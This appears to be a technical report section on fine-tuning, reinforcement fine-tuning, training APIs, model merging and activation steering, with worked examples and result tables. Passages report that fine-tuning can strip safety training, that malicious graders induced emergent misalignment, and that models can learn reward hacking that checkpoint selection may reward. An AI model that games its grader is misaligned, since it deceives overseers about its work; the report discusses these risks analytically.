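Microsoft's customers can influence the loss in one small way, by giving any reply in a sample conversation a weight of 0 or 1. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the biggest city in France, gets "Paris", and asks for more sarcasm. The plain reply has weight 0, so the model learns only from the sarcastic reply that follows.

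A larger restriction concerns reasoning. Google's supervised tuning omits the model's thinking, and Google suggests turning thinking off or to its lowest setting when using a tuned model. This suits tasks the model can answer immediately, but on hard problems the customer may lose much of what a reasoning model gains by working at length. In distillation experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a small open model learned far more school mathematics from worked solutions than from answers alone. A customer can include working in the visible part of each example answer, but cannot train the model's hidden reasoning this way.

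Google also offers full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists it alongside LoRA and describes it as having higher potential quality at a higher cost.

### How well endpoints teach new facts

Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on three OpenAI models and two Google ones, using the companies' own fine-tuning services. They trained on short question-and-answer pairs of four kinds:

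- 50 questions about news from September 2024, after the models' training data ended
- 150 facts about 25 invented people, such as their weight and favourite colour
- 50 real changes to medical guidelines
- 50 invented new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a Python library

They trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts and 20 on changed ones, then asked each question both as trained and in a form that required the model to use the fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

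| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| People, as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| People, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Guidelines, as trained | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
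| Function names, as trained | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Function names, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The OpenAI models could recite almost everything they were taught but could apply much less of it. For example, GPT-4o learned that the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a lung infection, had risen from 60 to 75. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it still recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

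The models also did not combine the facts they had learned. On yes/no questions such as whether an invented person weighs over 150 pounds, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, the largest improvement of the five models but still below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions comparing two people, its accuracy fell from 37% to 30%.

These figures are probably somewhat high, because Wu and colleagues reported each model's best score across the numbers of epochs they tried. But they trained on only one wording of each fact, and a customer who wrote several might get better results. Longer training might also help, because scores on the reworded questions were still rising after the models had memorised the originals. All five models are now old.

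Wu and colleagues did not train an open-weight model for comparison, so their study can't show whether the limits they found come from fine-tuning itself or from these services. The gap between the two companies suggests that the service matters a great deal. After the same 30 epochs on the same news questions, GPT-4o could recite every answer and Gemini 1.5 Pro could recite none. The Gemini models mostly kept replying that they knew of no such person, and Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's tuning was too weak to overcome the training behind those refusals. Someone with the weights could check this by training every layer and seeing whether the refusals disappeared. Google's customers could adjust only a few settings, and Wu and colleagues left one of them, the adapter size, at its default.

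For a small body of facts, putting them in the prompt is simpler than fine-tuning. All 150 facts about the invented people would take a couple of thousand tokens. A tuned model that answers one in five reworded questions correctly is a poor alternative, although Wu and colleagues rightly point out that retrieval gets expensive over many queries and that models sometimes fail to use the document they are given.

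### Formats and skills

Providers recommend fine-tuning mainly to change how a model behaves. Google's examples include one-word classifications and chat summaries that replace the speakers' names with numbered labels. Researchers have used OpenAI's service for tasks such as sorting legal rules, scoring exams and summarising Russian text. Wu and colleagues describe these tasks as mostly style transfer or classification.

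Tuning a model on worked examples can also remove the need to include them in the prompt, though the tuned model might be less accurate. In Lee and colleagues' classification tests, a full set of examples added about 12,000 tokens to each request. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens, those examples would cost $36,000 over a million requests, before any discount for repeated text.

For harder skills, the better evidence comes from models whose weights the researchers had. Fine-tuning on Lù and Reddy's demonstrations, which included the teacher's reasoning, raised an open-weight web agent's success rate by about 10 percentage points. A provider's endpoint could accept the same text as visible output. The gain on a closed model would probably depend on how capable the model already is, since a strong model benefits less from another model's demonstrations.

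A tuned model can also do worse when it is used differently from how it was trained. Microsoft warns that this may happen if the customer changes the system message (the standing instructions) used in training. Google warns that forcing a tuned Gemini model's replies into a fixed format can lower their quality, because the tuning did not apply that constraint.

### Which closed models customers can tune in December 2026

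None of the closed models on these services' lists for supervised tuning is a current flagship.

| Provider | Closed models open to supervised tuning | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | May 2026 |
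| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | late 2025 |

Google's tuning service is the most up to date. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, and Google's code-security tool still uses that model by default. The announcements of the Gemini 4 models, which started in October, mention no tuning. Google's other developer service, the Gemini API, lost its last tunable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

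OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and its remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), so the GPT-4o entry may already be out of date. Microsoft also fine-tunes several models it classes as open, including Mistral's Ministral-3B.

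The entry for Amazon comes from a table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The only Claude model in the table that customers could tune was Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon. It was older and smaller than Anthropic's flagship at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table lists no tuning service for xAI's Grok 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Customers used to be able to fine-tune models closer to the frontier. In 2024, Wu and colleagues could tune GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in late 2025 Google still offered tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship. Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down in June 2026. One customer with a tuned version in a live product planned to move to Gemini 3, but no Gemini 3 model could be tuned at the time. The customer asked for a rough timeline for tuning in a post on Google's forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available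 for Gemini 3.x models on Vertex AI?*

The shift to reasoning models may explain part of the retreat. Microsoft lists supervised tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without a long hidden reasoning trace. For the reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5, it lists only reward-based training, which for GPT-5 is limited to a private preview.

### Why providers hesitate

Fine-tuning can undo safety training, as Zhan and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF protections in GPT-4 via fine-tuning* (2023), which Wu and colleagues cite. Developers use RLHF, which is training on human ratings, partly to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuning service therefore weakens one of Shevlane's main reasons for keeping a model behind an API.

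A customer can also weaken a model's caution by accident. Wu and colleagues taught their models that the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees. When they changed the year in the question to 2030, the model still answered 103, although nobody could know. Across the news questions, the fine-tuned OpenAI models correctly declined to answer questions about the future only 4% to 10% of the time. Declining to predict a temperature and refusing a dangerous request are different behaviors, but both are trained, and a few dozen harmless examples were enough to override the first.

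Providers can respond by screening the uploaded examples, testing the tuned model, or limiting how strongly customers can train it. If Wu and colleagues are right about Gemini, a limit that makes tuning too weak to remove unwanted refusals may also make it too weak to teach the model the customer's facts.

Serving tuned models also costs the provider money. Adapters save memory, but the provider has to keep each one ready, and hardware can sit idle when a customer sends few requests. The provider also has to keep the old base model running as long as customers depend on adapters built for it. Microsoft passes on some of these costs through an hourly fee for each deployed model, used or not, and deletes deployments after 15 days without a request. At an assumed $2 an hour, hosting costs about $1,460 a month, which is about 15 cents a message for a shop that classifies 10,000 messages a month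 and 0.15 cents for one that classifies a million. Google can charge a premium for the use of some tuned models, and since November 2026 it can apply the same premium to capacity that customers reserve in advance.

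## Reinforcement learning as a hosted service and on held weights

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but, unlike supervised fine-tuning, doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader (a program or another model) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one.

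### Why the reward alone is not enough

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training tries to raise the average reward:

average reward = sum over all answers of p(y) × r(y)

Only p(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient of the average reward is the sum of r(y) × gradient of p(y). The gradient of log p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), which turns the sum into

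sum over all answers of p(y) × r(y) × gradient of log p(y)

This is an average over the answers the model would write. The software can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging. The result is the policy gradient ("policy" means a model's way of choosing its outputs). *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, traces current methods back to REINFORCE, an early algorithm that worked this way.

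A caller at a chat endpoint can sample answers and compute their rewards, but can't compute the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose a grader gives the toy model 1 point for completing "The kettle is" with "on" and nothing for "hot" or "blue". A caller who could see the probabilities could work out the slopes for the three logits, as in supervised training, but the provider would still have to backpropagate them to the weights.

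Callers can still use rewards to pick the best of several samples, rewrite the prompt as GEPA does, or train a small advisor model of their own.

A supervised fine-tuning endpoint allows a closer approximation of reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, only the right answers contribute to the gradient, each as it would in supervised training. The customer can therefore sample answers, upload the right ones as training examples, and repeat, with a separate fine-tuning job for each round.

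### One update with GRPO

If every reward is positive, the plain formula raises the probability of every sampled answer, including the poor ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, the reward the model would normally get on that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. GRPO is now the foundation of many training pipelines, according to *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026).

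*Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025) uses a simple form of the rule. For a group of G answers, each answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, and the loss is

−(1/G) × sum of A × log p(answer) + β × KL(current model, starting model)

The KL term is the divergence used in distillation. It limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and β sets the strength of this limit.

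Suppose the toy model writes four answers to "The kettle is":

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0 | −0.25 |
| "hot" | 0 | −0.25 |
| "on" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "blue" | 0 | −0.25 |

Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the update to each logit is the total advantage of the answers that used that word, divided by four. This gives −0.125 for "hot", 0.1875 for "on" and −0.0625 for "blue". The KL term contributes nothing yet because the model hasn't changed. Adding these updates to the logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the probability of "on" from 0.24 to 0.31.

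An answer may be thousands of tokens long, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every token gets the same advantage, including those in a mistaken step of a solution that still reached the right answer. Training needs many samples to average out this misplaced credit.

The software often makes several updates from one batch of answers, which could push the model too far based on a few samples. The version of GRPO in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) therefore divides each answer's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. In the toy batch, that ratio is 1.25 for "on". With a limit of 1.2, this batch would stop pushing "on" up once its probability had risen by 20%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes two scaling steps from the original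 method.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain a success, so more than nine groups in ten have no effect. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain a success.

All three ways of running reinforcement learning repeat the same four steps, but they divide the work differently:

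| Step | Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning | Training API | Held weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | provider | provider, when the user's program asks | user |
| Grade them | provider, using the customer's grader | user | user |
| Update the weights | provider | provider, using the user's choice of loss | user |
| Save the result | provider | provider, with a copy for the user | user |

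### Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning: OpenAI's o4-mini

The best-documented service for a closed model is OpenAI's for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* works through the example of a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. For each question, the model has to choose "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. A job goes as follows:

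1. The customer uploads up to 50,000 training prompts and up to 1,000 test prompts, each with any reference answers the grader needs. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred.
2. The customer defines a grader.
3. OpenAI screens both sets of data automatically.
4. OpenAI's software samples several answers per prompt, runs the grader on them, and applies policy-gradient updates.
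5. It saves a checkpoint whenever it tests the model on the test prompts, and keeps the three with the highest average reward. The customer can also pause the job to get an extra checkpoint.
6. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, such as illicit advice and violence, and blocks the customer from deploying it if too many answers fail in any of them.

OpenAI's *Graders* describes the scoring tools:

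| Grader | How it scores | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the answer matches or contains a reference, otherwise 0 | exact text only |
| Text similarity | how closely the answer resembles a reference text | a menu of standard measures |
| Model | another model follows written scoring instructions | nine OpenAI models to choose from |
| Python | the customer's code returns a number | 256 KB of code, two minutes, 2 GB of memory, no network |
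| Multigrader | a formula combines several scores | cannot contain another multigrader |

In the security example, half the grade comes from a string check on the label and half from a model's score for the explanation. An answer with the right label and an explanation scored 0.5 gets 0.75. If only the label were graded, a model guessing among three labels would be correct about a third of the time, and training would reward whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. OpenAI therefore advises customers to choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess.

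OpenAI also tells customers that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through this service, which follows from the zero advantages in GRPO. The same holds for a model that already gets full marks. Partial credit can help because some failed answers may be better than others. OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve.

The Python grader has no network access, so it can't query a customer's database or call another company's model. Microsoft also hosts o4-mini, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a preview of a grader that calls an endpoint the customer runs, which would remove this limit.

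OpenAI lists style among the possible goals of reinforcement fine-tuning, while Microsoft (2026) advises against using it for style or tone and recommends prompts or supervised tuning instead. Microsoft's advice seems sounder where graders can't agree on what good style is, since OpenAI says the method works best when independent experts would reach the same answer.

Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning can change a closed model's hidden reasoning, which supervised tuning generally can't. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* notes that OpenAI doesn't let customers train its reasoning models on reasoning they wrote themselves. Customers can instead use a grader to make successful reasoning more common without writing or seeing it.

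Screening the uploaded data may miss a harmful job, because the harm can come from the grader. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used an internal version of the service to train o3-mini models on 6,000 invented prompts, with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. In all but one of these runs, the final model scored near the top of its grader's scale. Models trained with graders that rewarded good answers never became misaligned. Testing the finished model is therefore a more important safeguard than screening the data.

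### Training APIs over open-weight models

Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, launched Tinker in October 2025. Tinker trains open-weight models on the company's hardware, but the user writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists four main calls, which make up a reinforcement learning loop like this:

1. The user's program calls "sample", and Tinker returns answers from the current model.
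2. The user's program grades the answers on the user's own machine.
3. The program sends the answers and their advantages to "forward_backward", with a loss function. Tinker computes the gradients. A call to "optim_step" then updates the weights.
4. The program calls "save_state" to store a checkpoint, and the user can download the trained weights.

Step 2 can include anything the user's computer can do. To train an agent, the program can run the model's tool calls between samples, as an ordinary scaffold does, and the reward can depend on the outcome after fifty such turns.

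According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the ready-made losses include PPO, importance sampling (which corrects for answers that came from an earlier version of the model) and the ordinary supervised loss. Users can also write their own losses, which lets them adopt new methods without waiting for a product that supports them. The lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) gives the example of self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from MIT researchers that uses expert demonstrations to guide a model as it learns from its own answers. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at using tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 63.2%.

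Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which Thinking Machines Lab believes do as well as full fine-tuning in many important cases, especially in reinforcement learning. Competitors have copied Tinker's design. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service where users write their own training loops for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and its *API Reference* describes server software that can train either an adapter or the full weights. Baseten, a hosting company, has a similar service with almost the same API calls and downloadable checkpoints.

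### Running it on your own hardware

With held weights, the user runs all four steps, usually with free software. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), a study of translation for languages with little training data, describes a small run. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-4B using the training library TRL, with vLLM to generate answers quickly. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and each of the 600 updates used a batch of 128. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 updates and chose the best one using separate data. If the batch size counts answers rather than prompts, the model wrote about 77,000 answers in total.

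Memory is often the limit. The same study had to halve both the number of answers per prompt and the batch size for Qwen3-8B, which is only twice as large. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) reports that its university team could fine-tune a model of at most 8 billion weights on one 48 GB GPU, even with a memory-saving form of LoRA and without reinforcement learning. A model with a trillion weights would take up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight, so it would need thirteen 80 GB GPUs before training began.

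Training APIs remove this limit, since Tinker's largest models have about a trillion weights. *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, from the University of Virginia, attributes most of the engineering difficulty of training to managing GPUs, memory and hardware failures, all of which the provider handles.

### What the user controls

| Control over | OpenAI's service for o4-mini | Tinker | Held weights |
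|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | five types of grader, within limits | any program the user can run | any program the user can run |
| Loss | OpenAI's own | five ready-made losses or the user's own | anything the user can write |
| Multi-step tool tasks | grader can score the tool calls in an answer | user's program runs the tools for as many turns as needed | same as Tinker |
| Reasoning traces | average length only | full text | full text |
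| Checkpoints | the best three, plus one at each pause | whenever the user's program asks | whenever the user's program asks |
| Export | none | download of the trained weights | a file from the start |

The row for multi-step tool tasks is the most likely to change. Microsoft has a private preview of "agentic" reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model makes tool calls during training and learns from the outcome. In its April post, Microsoft advises customers to design the tools to cover every decision the model has to make. For example, a model that should learn when to escalate a problem to a colleague needs one tool to check whether the colleague is available and another to send the message. The tools also have to handle training traffic, because hundreds of attempts may call them at once.

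### Measured gains

The best evidence comes from researchers who held the weights. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) cites the original GRPO result, in which a model specialised in mathematics improved its score on school mathematics problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. Gains can be much larger when the model starts with a lower score, as with Ouyang and colleagues' directly trained model on AIME 2024.

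*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) trained small models to use large collections of tools and compared their scores before and after training, using the same scaffold for both. With a strong general-purpose model as judge, Qwen2.5-7B's task score rose from 2.33 to 3.02 and Qwen3-4B's from 2.73 to 3.25. When a small model graded the answers against a rubric instead, the scores reached 3.18 and 3.87, so a clear grading standard seems to have mattered more than a powerful judge.

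The paper summarises its gains as 35% to 65%. The rubric gains were 36% and 42%, and the general-purpose judge produced gains of only 30% and 19%. The 65% figure seems to come from a score that rose from 2.36 to 3.91, partly through a change in how the model called its tools. Without that change, the score reached 3.48, a gain of 47%.

For the hosted service, the published results come mainly from OpenAI's customers. VentureBeat lists several that OpenAI presented when it opened the service in 2025:

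| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy |
| Harvey | extracting citations from legal documents | 20% higher F1 score, matching GPT-4o |
| Milo | complicated scheduling | 25 points more correct |
| SafetyKit | content moderation | F1 score from 86% to 90% |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Only SafetyKit's result includes both the starting and the final score. Without both, a "39% improvement" could mean a rise from 30% to 42%, or from 50% to 89%. OpenAI also chose which customers to present, and customers whose jobs failed had little reason to publish. These cases show that the service can help on narrow tasks with clear answers, but they don't show the typical gain.

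### Costs

When the service opened, OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, plus the usual price for any tokens its models used in grading. OpenAI's guide includes the log of one step in a 20-step job. The step involved about 500 answers, with an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens each, and took about 12 minutes, including just under four for sampling and just under seven for training. If every step took as long, the job would last about four hours and cost $406. Grading would add about $20 if GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

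At an assumed rent of $1 an hour per GPU, $406 would pay for eight GPUs for about 50 hours. That is a lot of training for a 4-billion-weight model, but o4-mini is a stronger starting point, and the user of the rented GPUs also has to do the engineering. Costs can grow quickly with longer jobs. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when training and grading costs reach $5,000, but a customer who resumes it has no further limit.

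The developer's own figures for Tinker are in a similar range. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a demonstration in which Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by itself. It prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its own errors in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The trained model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower. In another test, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning on an investment-analysis task to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200. A better starting model can reduce the training needed as well as improve the result.

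### Services and models in late 2026

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning supports only o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down in October 2026, before the fine-tuning service itself ends. Microsoft planned to let existing customers keep training o4-mini after the base model retired that month. In May, Microsoft also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from private preview to general availability, but only for customers it invites. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so even these customers can't train a current flagship model.

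The choice of open-weight models, by contrast, has grown. Tinker began with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families, and Thinking Machines Lab has since added more than 20 from Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and its own Inkling family. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first Inkling model in July, with 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. Inkling 2 Small followed in November with 594 billion weights, which the company promised to publish a week later.

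| Service | Models | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | existing customers, until the model shuts down |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | invited customers |
| Tinker | open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights | anyone who signs up |
| Together AI | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and other open-weight models | anyone who signs up |

### What hosted customers lose besides the weights

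Researchers often run supervised training before reinforcement learning, but hosted customers can't do this with o4-mini or GPT-5. The building-regulations study that cites the GRPO result argues that general models lack the specialist knowledge to benefit from GRPO alone, and proposes a supervised stage to supply it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) began with a 36-billion-weight model that had already trained on about 10,000 examples. It then used 500 software tasks for reinforcement learning, excluding any the model had solved in all five trial runs. If o4-mini always fails a hosted customer's task, the customer can only put the missing knowledge in the prompt or give partial credit.

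Hosted customers also find it harder to detect reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. Microsoft advises watching for grades that rise while answer quality falls, and for tool calls that pass the grader's checks but make no sense. Someone who holds the weights can also read the model's reasoning, which may plainly describe the shortcut. OpenAI's graders receive the final text and tool calls, and the customer can see how many reasoning tokens the model used but not the reasoning itself.

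The rule for saving checkpoints makes this worse. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward, and a model that has learned to exploit the grader will score high. An earlier checkpoint that did the task without exploiting the grader may score lower, and OpenAI would then discard it. Customers can pause the job regularly and test each checkpoint against a different standard, such as human experts' judgment.

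Training APIs avoid most of these losses, because the user sees the full text, chooses when to save and can take the result elsewhere. The user is still limited to the models the provider offers and, on Tinker, to training an adapter. Tinker's four main calls return no activations, so a user who wants to study or edit them has to download the trained weights and run them on another machine.

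## Merging models and editing activations

The case for needing a model's weights is strongest for merging and activation editing. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one set. Activation editing changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

### Averaging weights and adding differences

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in a base model, and fine-tuning two copies separately moves it to 1.4 in one and 0.8 in the other. The average is 1.1, which keeps only half of each change.

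Task arithmetic works with the changes instead. It subtracts the base from each tuned model, multiplies each difference by a chosen strength, and adds the results to the base:

new weight = base + s₁ × (tuned₁ − base) + s₂ × (tuned₂ − base)

The differences here are 0.4 and −0.2. With both strengths at 1, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. With both at 0.5, it is 1.1, the average of the two models' weights, so averaging is a special case.

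Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested it mostly on image classifiers. Merging two specialist models gave one model that kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. A negative strength subtracts a skill. They trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic replies fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted general text almost as well as before.

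Merging improved models much less on tasks they had already been trained for. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google text model, on four language tasks, then searched 427 public models for a weight difference to add to each fine-tuned model. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents, whereas methods that combine several models token by token have to run them all.

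### Conflicting changes

In the example, the two copies moved the weight in opposite directions, so adding the changes cancels part of each. TIES, a popular variant, tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. Drop the small changes, for instance all but the largest 10% in each layer.
2. For each weight, find the direction in which the remaining changes are larger in total.
3. Average only the changes in that direction and add the result to the base.

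If both changes survive the first step, the merge keeps the upward one because 0.4 is larger than 0.2, and the merged weight is 1.4. Another variant, DARE, sets a random share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest. If it drops half of them, a change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8.

Studies disagree about whether these refinements help. In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026), TIES beat task arithmetic on all four small models in tests of instruction-following, mathematics, several languages and safety. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, TIES scored 51.0% and task arithmetic 43.5%.

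*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on four open-weight models, each with 12 public fine-tuned versions. It combined 2 to 12 versions of each model and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than their base model. Merging all 12 by task arithmetic beat the base model by about 1 percentage point on average, and merging them with TIES beat it by about 0.1 percentage points.

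Part of the disagreement may come from Hitit and colleagues applying TIES at a tenth of full strength. The public models they merged also had overlapping or conflicting purposes, and TIES may work better on models specialized for separate tasks. They report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned version for three of the four base models, but that comparison looks unreliable because, in the same table, nine of the 12 individual versions of Qwen3-4B beat the one labelled the best.

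Choosing models carefully may matter more than the merging formula. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that simply averaging well-chosen models gave more stable results than TIES and DARE, which did much worse at using tools. TIES and DARE combined scored 0% on one measure of a tool-use benchmark.

### Why the models usually need a common ancestor

All of these formulas combine weights at the same position in different models, so the models must have the same architecture. They usually also need to come from the same base model, because weights at the same position can play different roles in models trained separately.

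Suppose neuron 1 responds to dates and neuron 2 to names in model A, and the reverse is true in model B. Both models work equally well because each model's later layers have learned its own arrangement. Averaging the models produces two neurons that each respond weakly to both dates and names, so the later layers no longer receive separate signals for them. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly keep its arrangement, so their weights still correspond.

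A merge can fail even when the models share an ancestor if it moves the weights too far. Two of the more elaborate methods that Hitit and colleagues tested moved the weights several times as far from the base model as the others did. Merging 12 models with these methods lowered the average score by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Ilharco and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned with large updates merged less well.

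*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) proposes a way to merge models from different families by reconciling their mismatched structures. The method averaged 82.6 on a set of language tests, compared with 79.5 for task arithmetic.

### Sakana AI's search over merges

Merging involves many settings, which people usually choose by intuition. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024). To get a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, it merged one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral-7B.

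Their recipe, a combination of DARE and TIES, had only six settings. For each source model, one setting fixed how many of its changes to keep and another how strongly to apply them. The search ran as follows:

1. Draw a small group of candidate settings at random.
2. Build a merged model from each candidate and score it on 1,069 practice problems in Japanese.
3. Shift the next draw towards the settings that scored best.
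4. Stop after 1,000 merged models and keep the best one.

The test used 250 other problems and counted an answer only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Better of the two mathematics models | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| TIES, standard settings | 4.4% | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
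| Best fine-tuned source model | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | – |

The search and the fine-tuning used the same 1,069 problems, so the search made better use of that data. The search also improved general Japanese ability, while fine-tuning mostly damaged it. The source models already had the necessary skills separately, which probably made this an unusually good case for merging. Adding eight irrelevant models to the pool lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%.

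Akiba and colleagues also searched for ways to stack whole layers from two models, which doesn't require the models to share an ancestor. Stacking alone reached 36.4%. Stacking layers from the merged model and the Japanese one reached 55.2%, but the resulting model was larger and scored lower on general Japanese.

The search needs no gradients, but testing 1,000 candidates on 1,069 problems takes about 1.07 million answers, roughly 14 times as many as in the small reinforcement-learning run on Qwen3-4B described earlier.

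### Adding a vector to a model's activations

Activation editing, or steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations as the model writes:

new h = h + α × v

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. If h is (1.0, 0.5), v is (0.2, −0.4) and α is 2, the next layer receives (1.4, −0.3). In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, h and v each have 4,096 numbers.

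A common way to find v is to compare average activations. The user runs the model on texts that show some behaviour, such as flattery, and on texts that don't, and records the activations at one layer. If the averages are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), the difference is v = (0.2, −0.4). A positive α then pushes the model towards flattery and a negative one pushes it away. For many behaviours, this takes a few hundred examples at most. It requires reading and writing activations but no gradients.

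*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that steering vectors worked best when researchers built them from the model's activations just before it produced the behaviour, and less well when they used text that already contained the behaviour.

Another source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label these directions with concepts and use them as v. Users can also train v with gradients, much as they would a soft prompt.

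### What steering changes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering with ordinary methods. It tested whether each method could make two small Gemma models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

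| Method | Average score over 500 concepts |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
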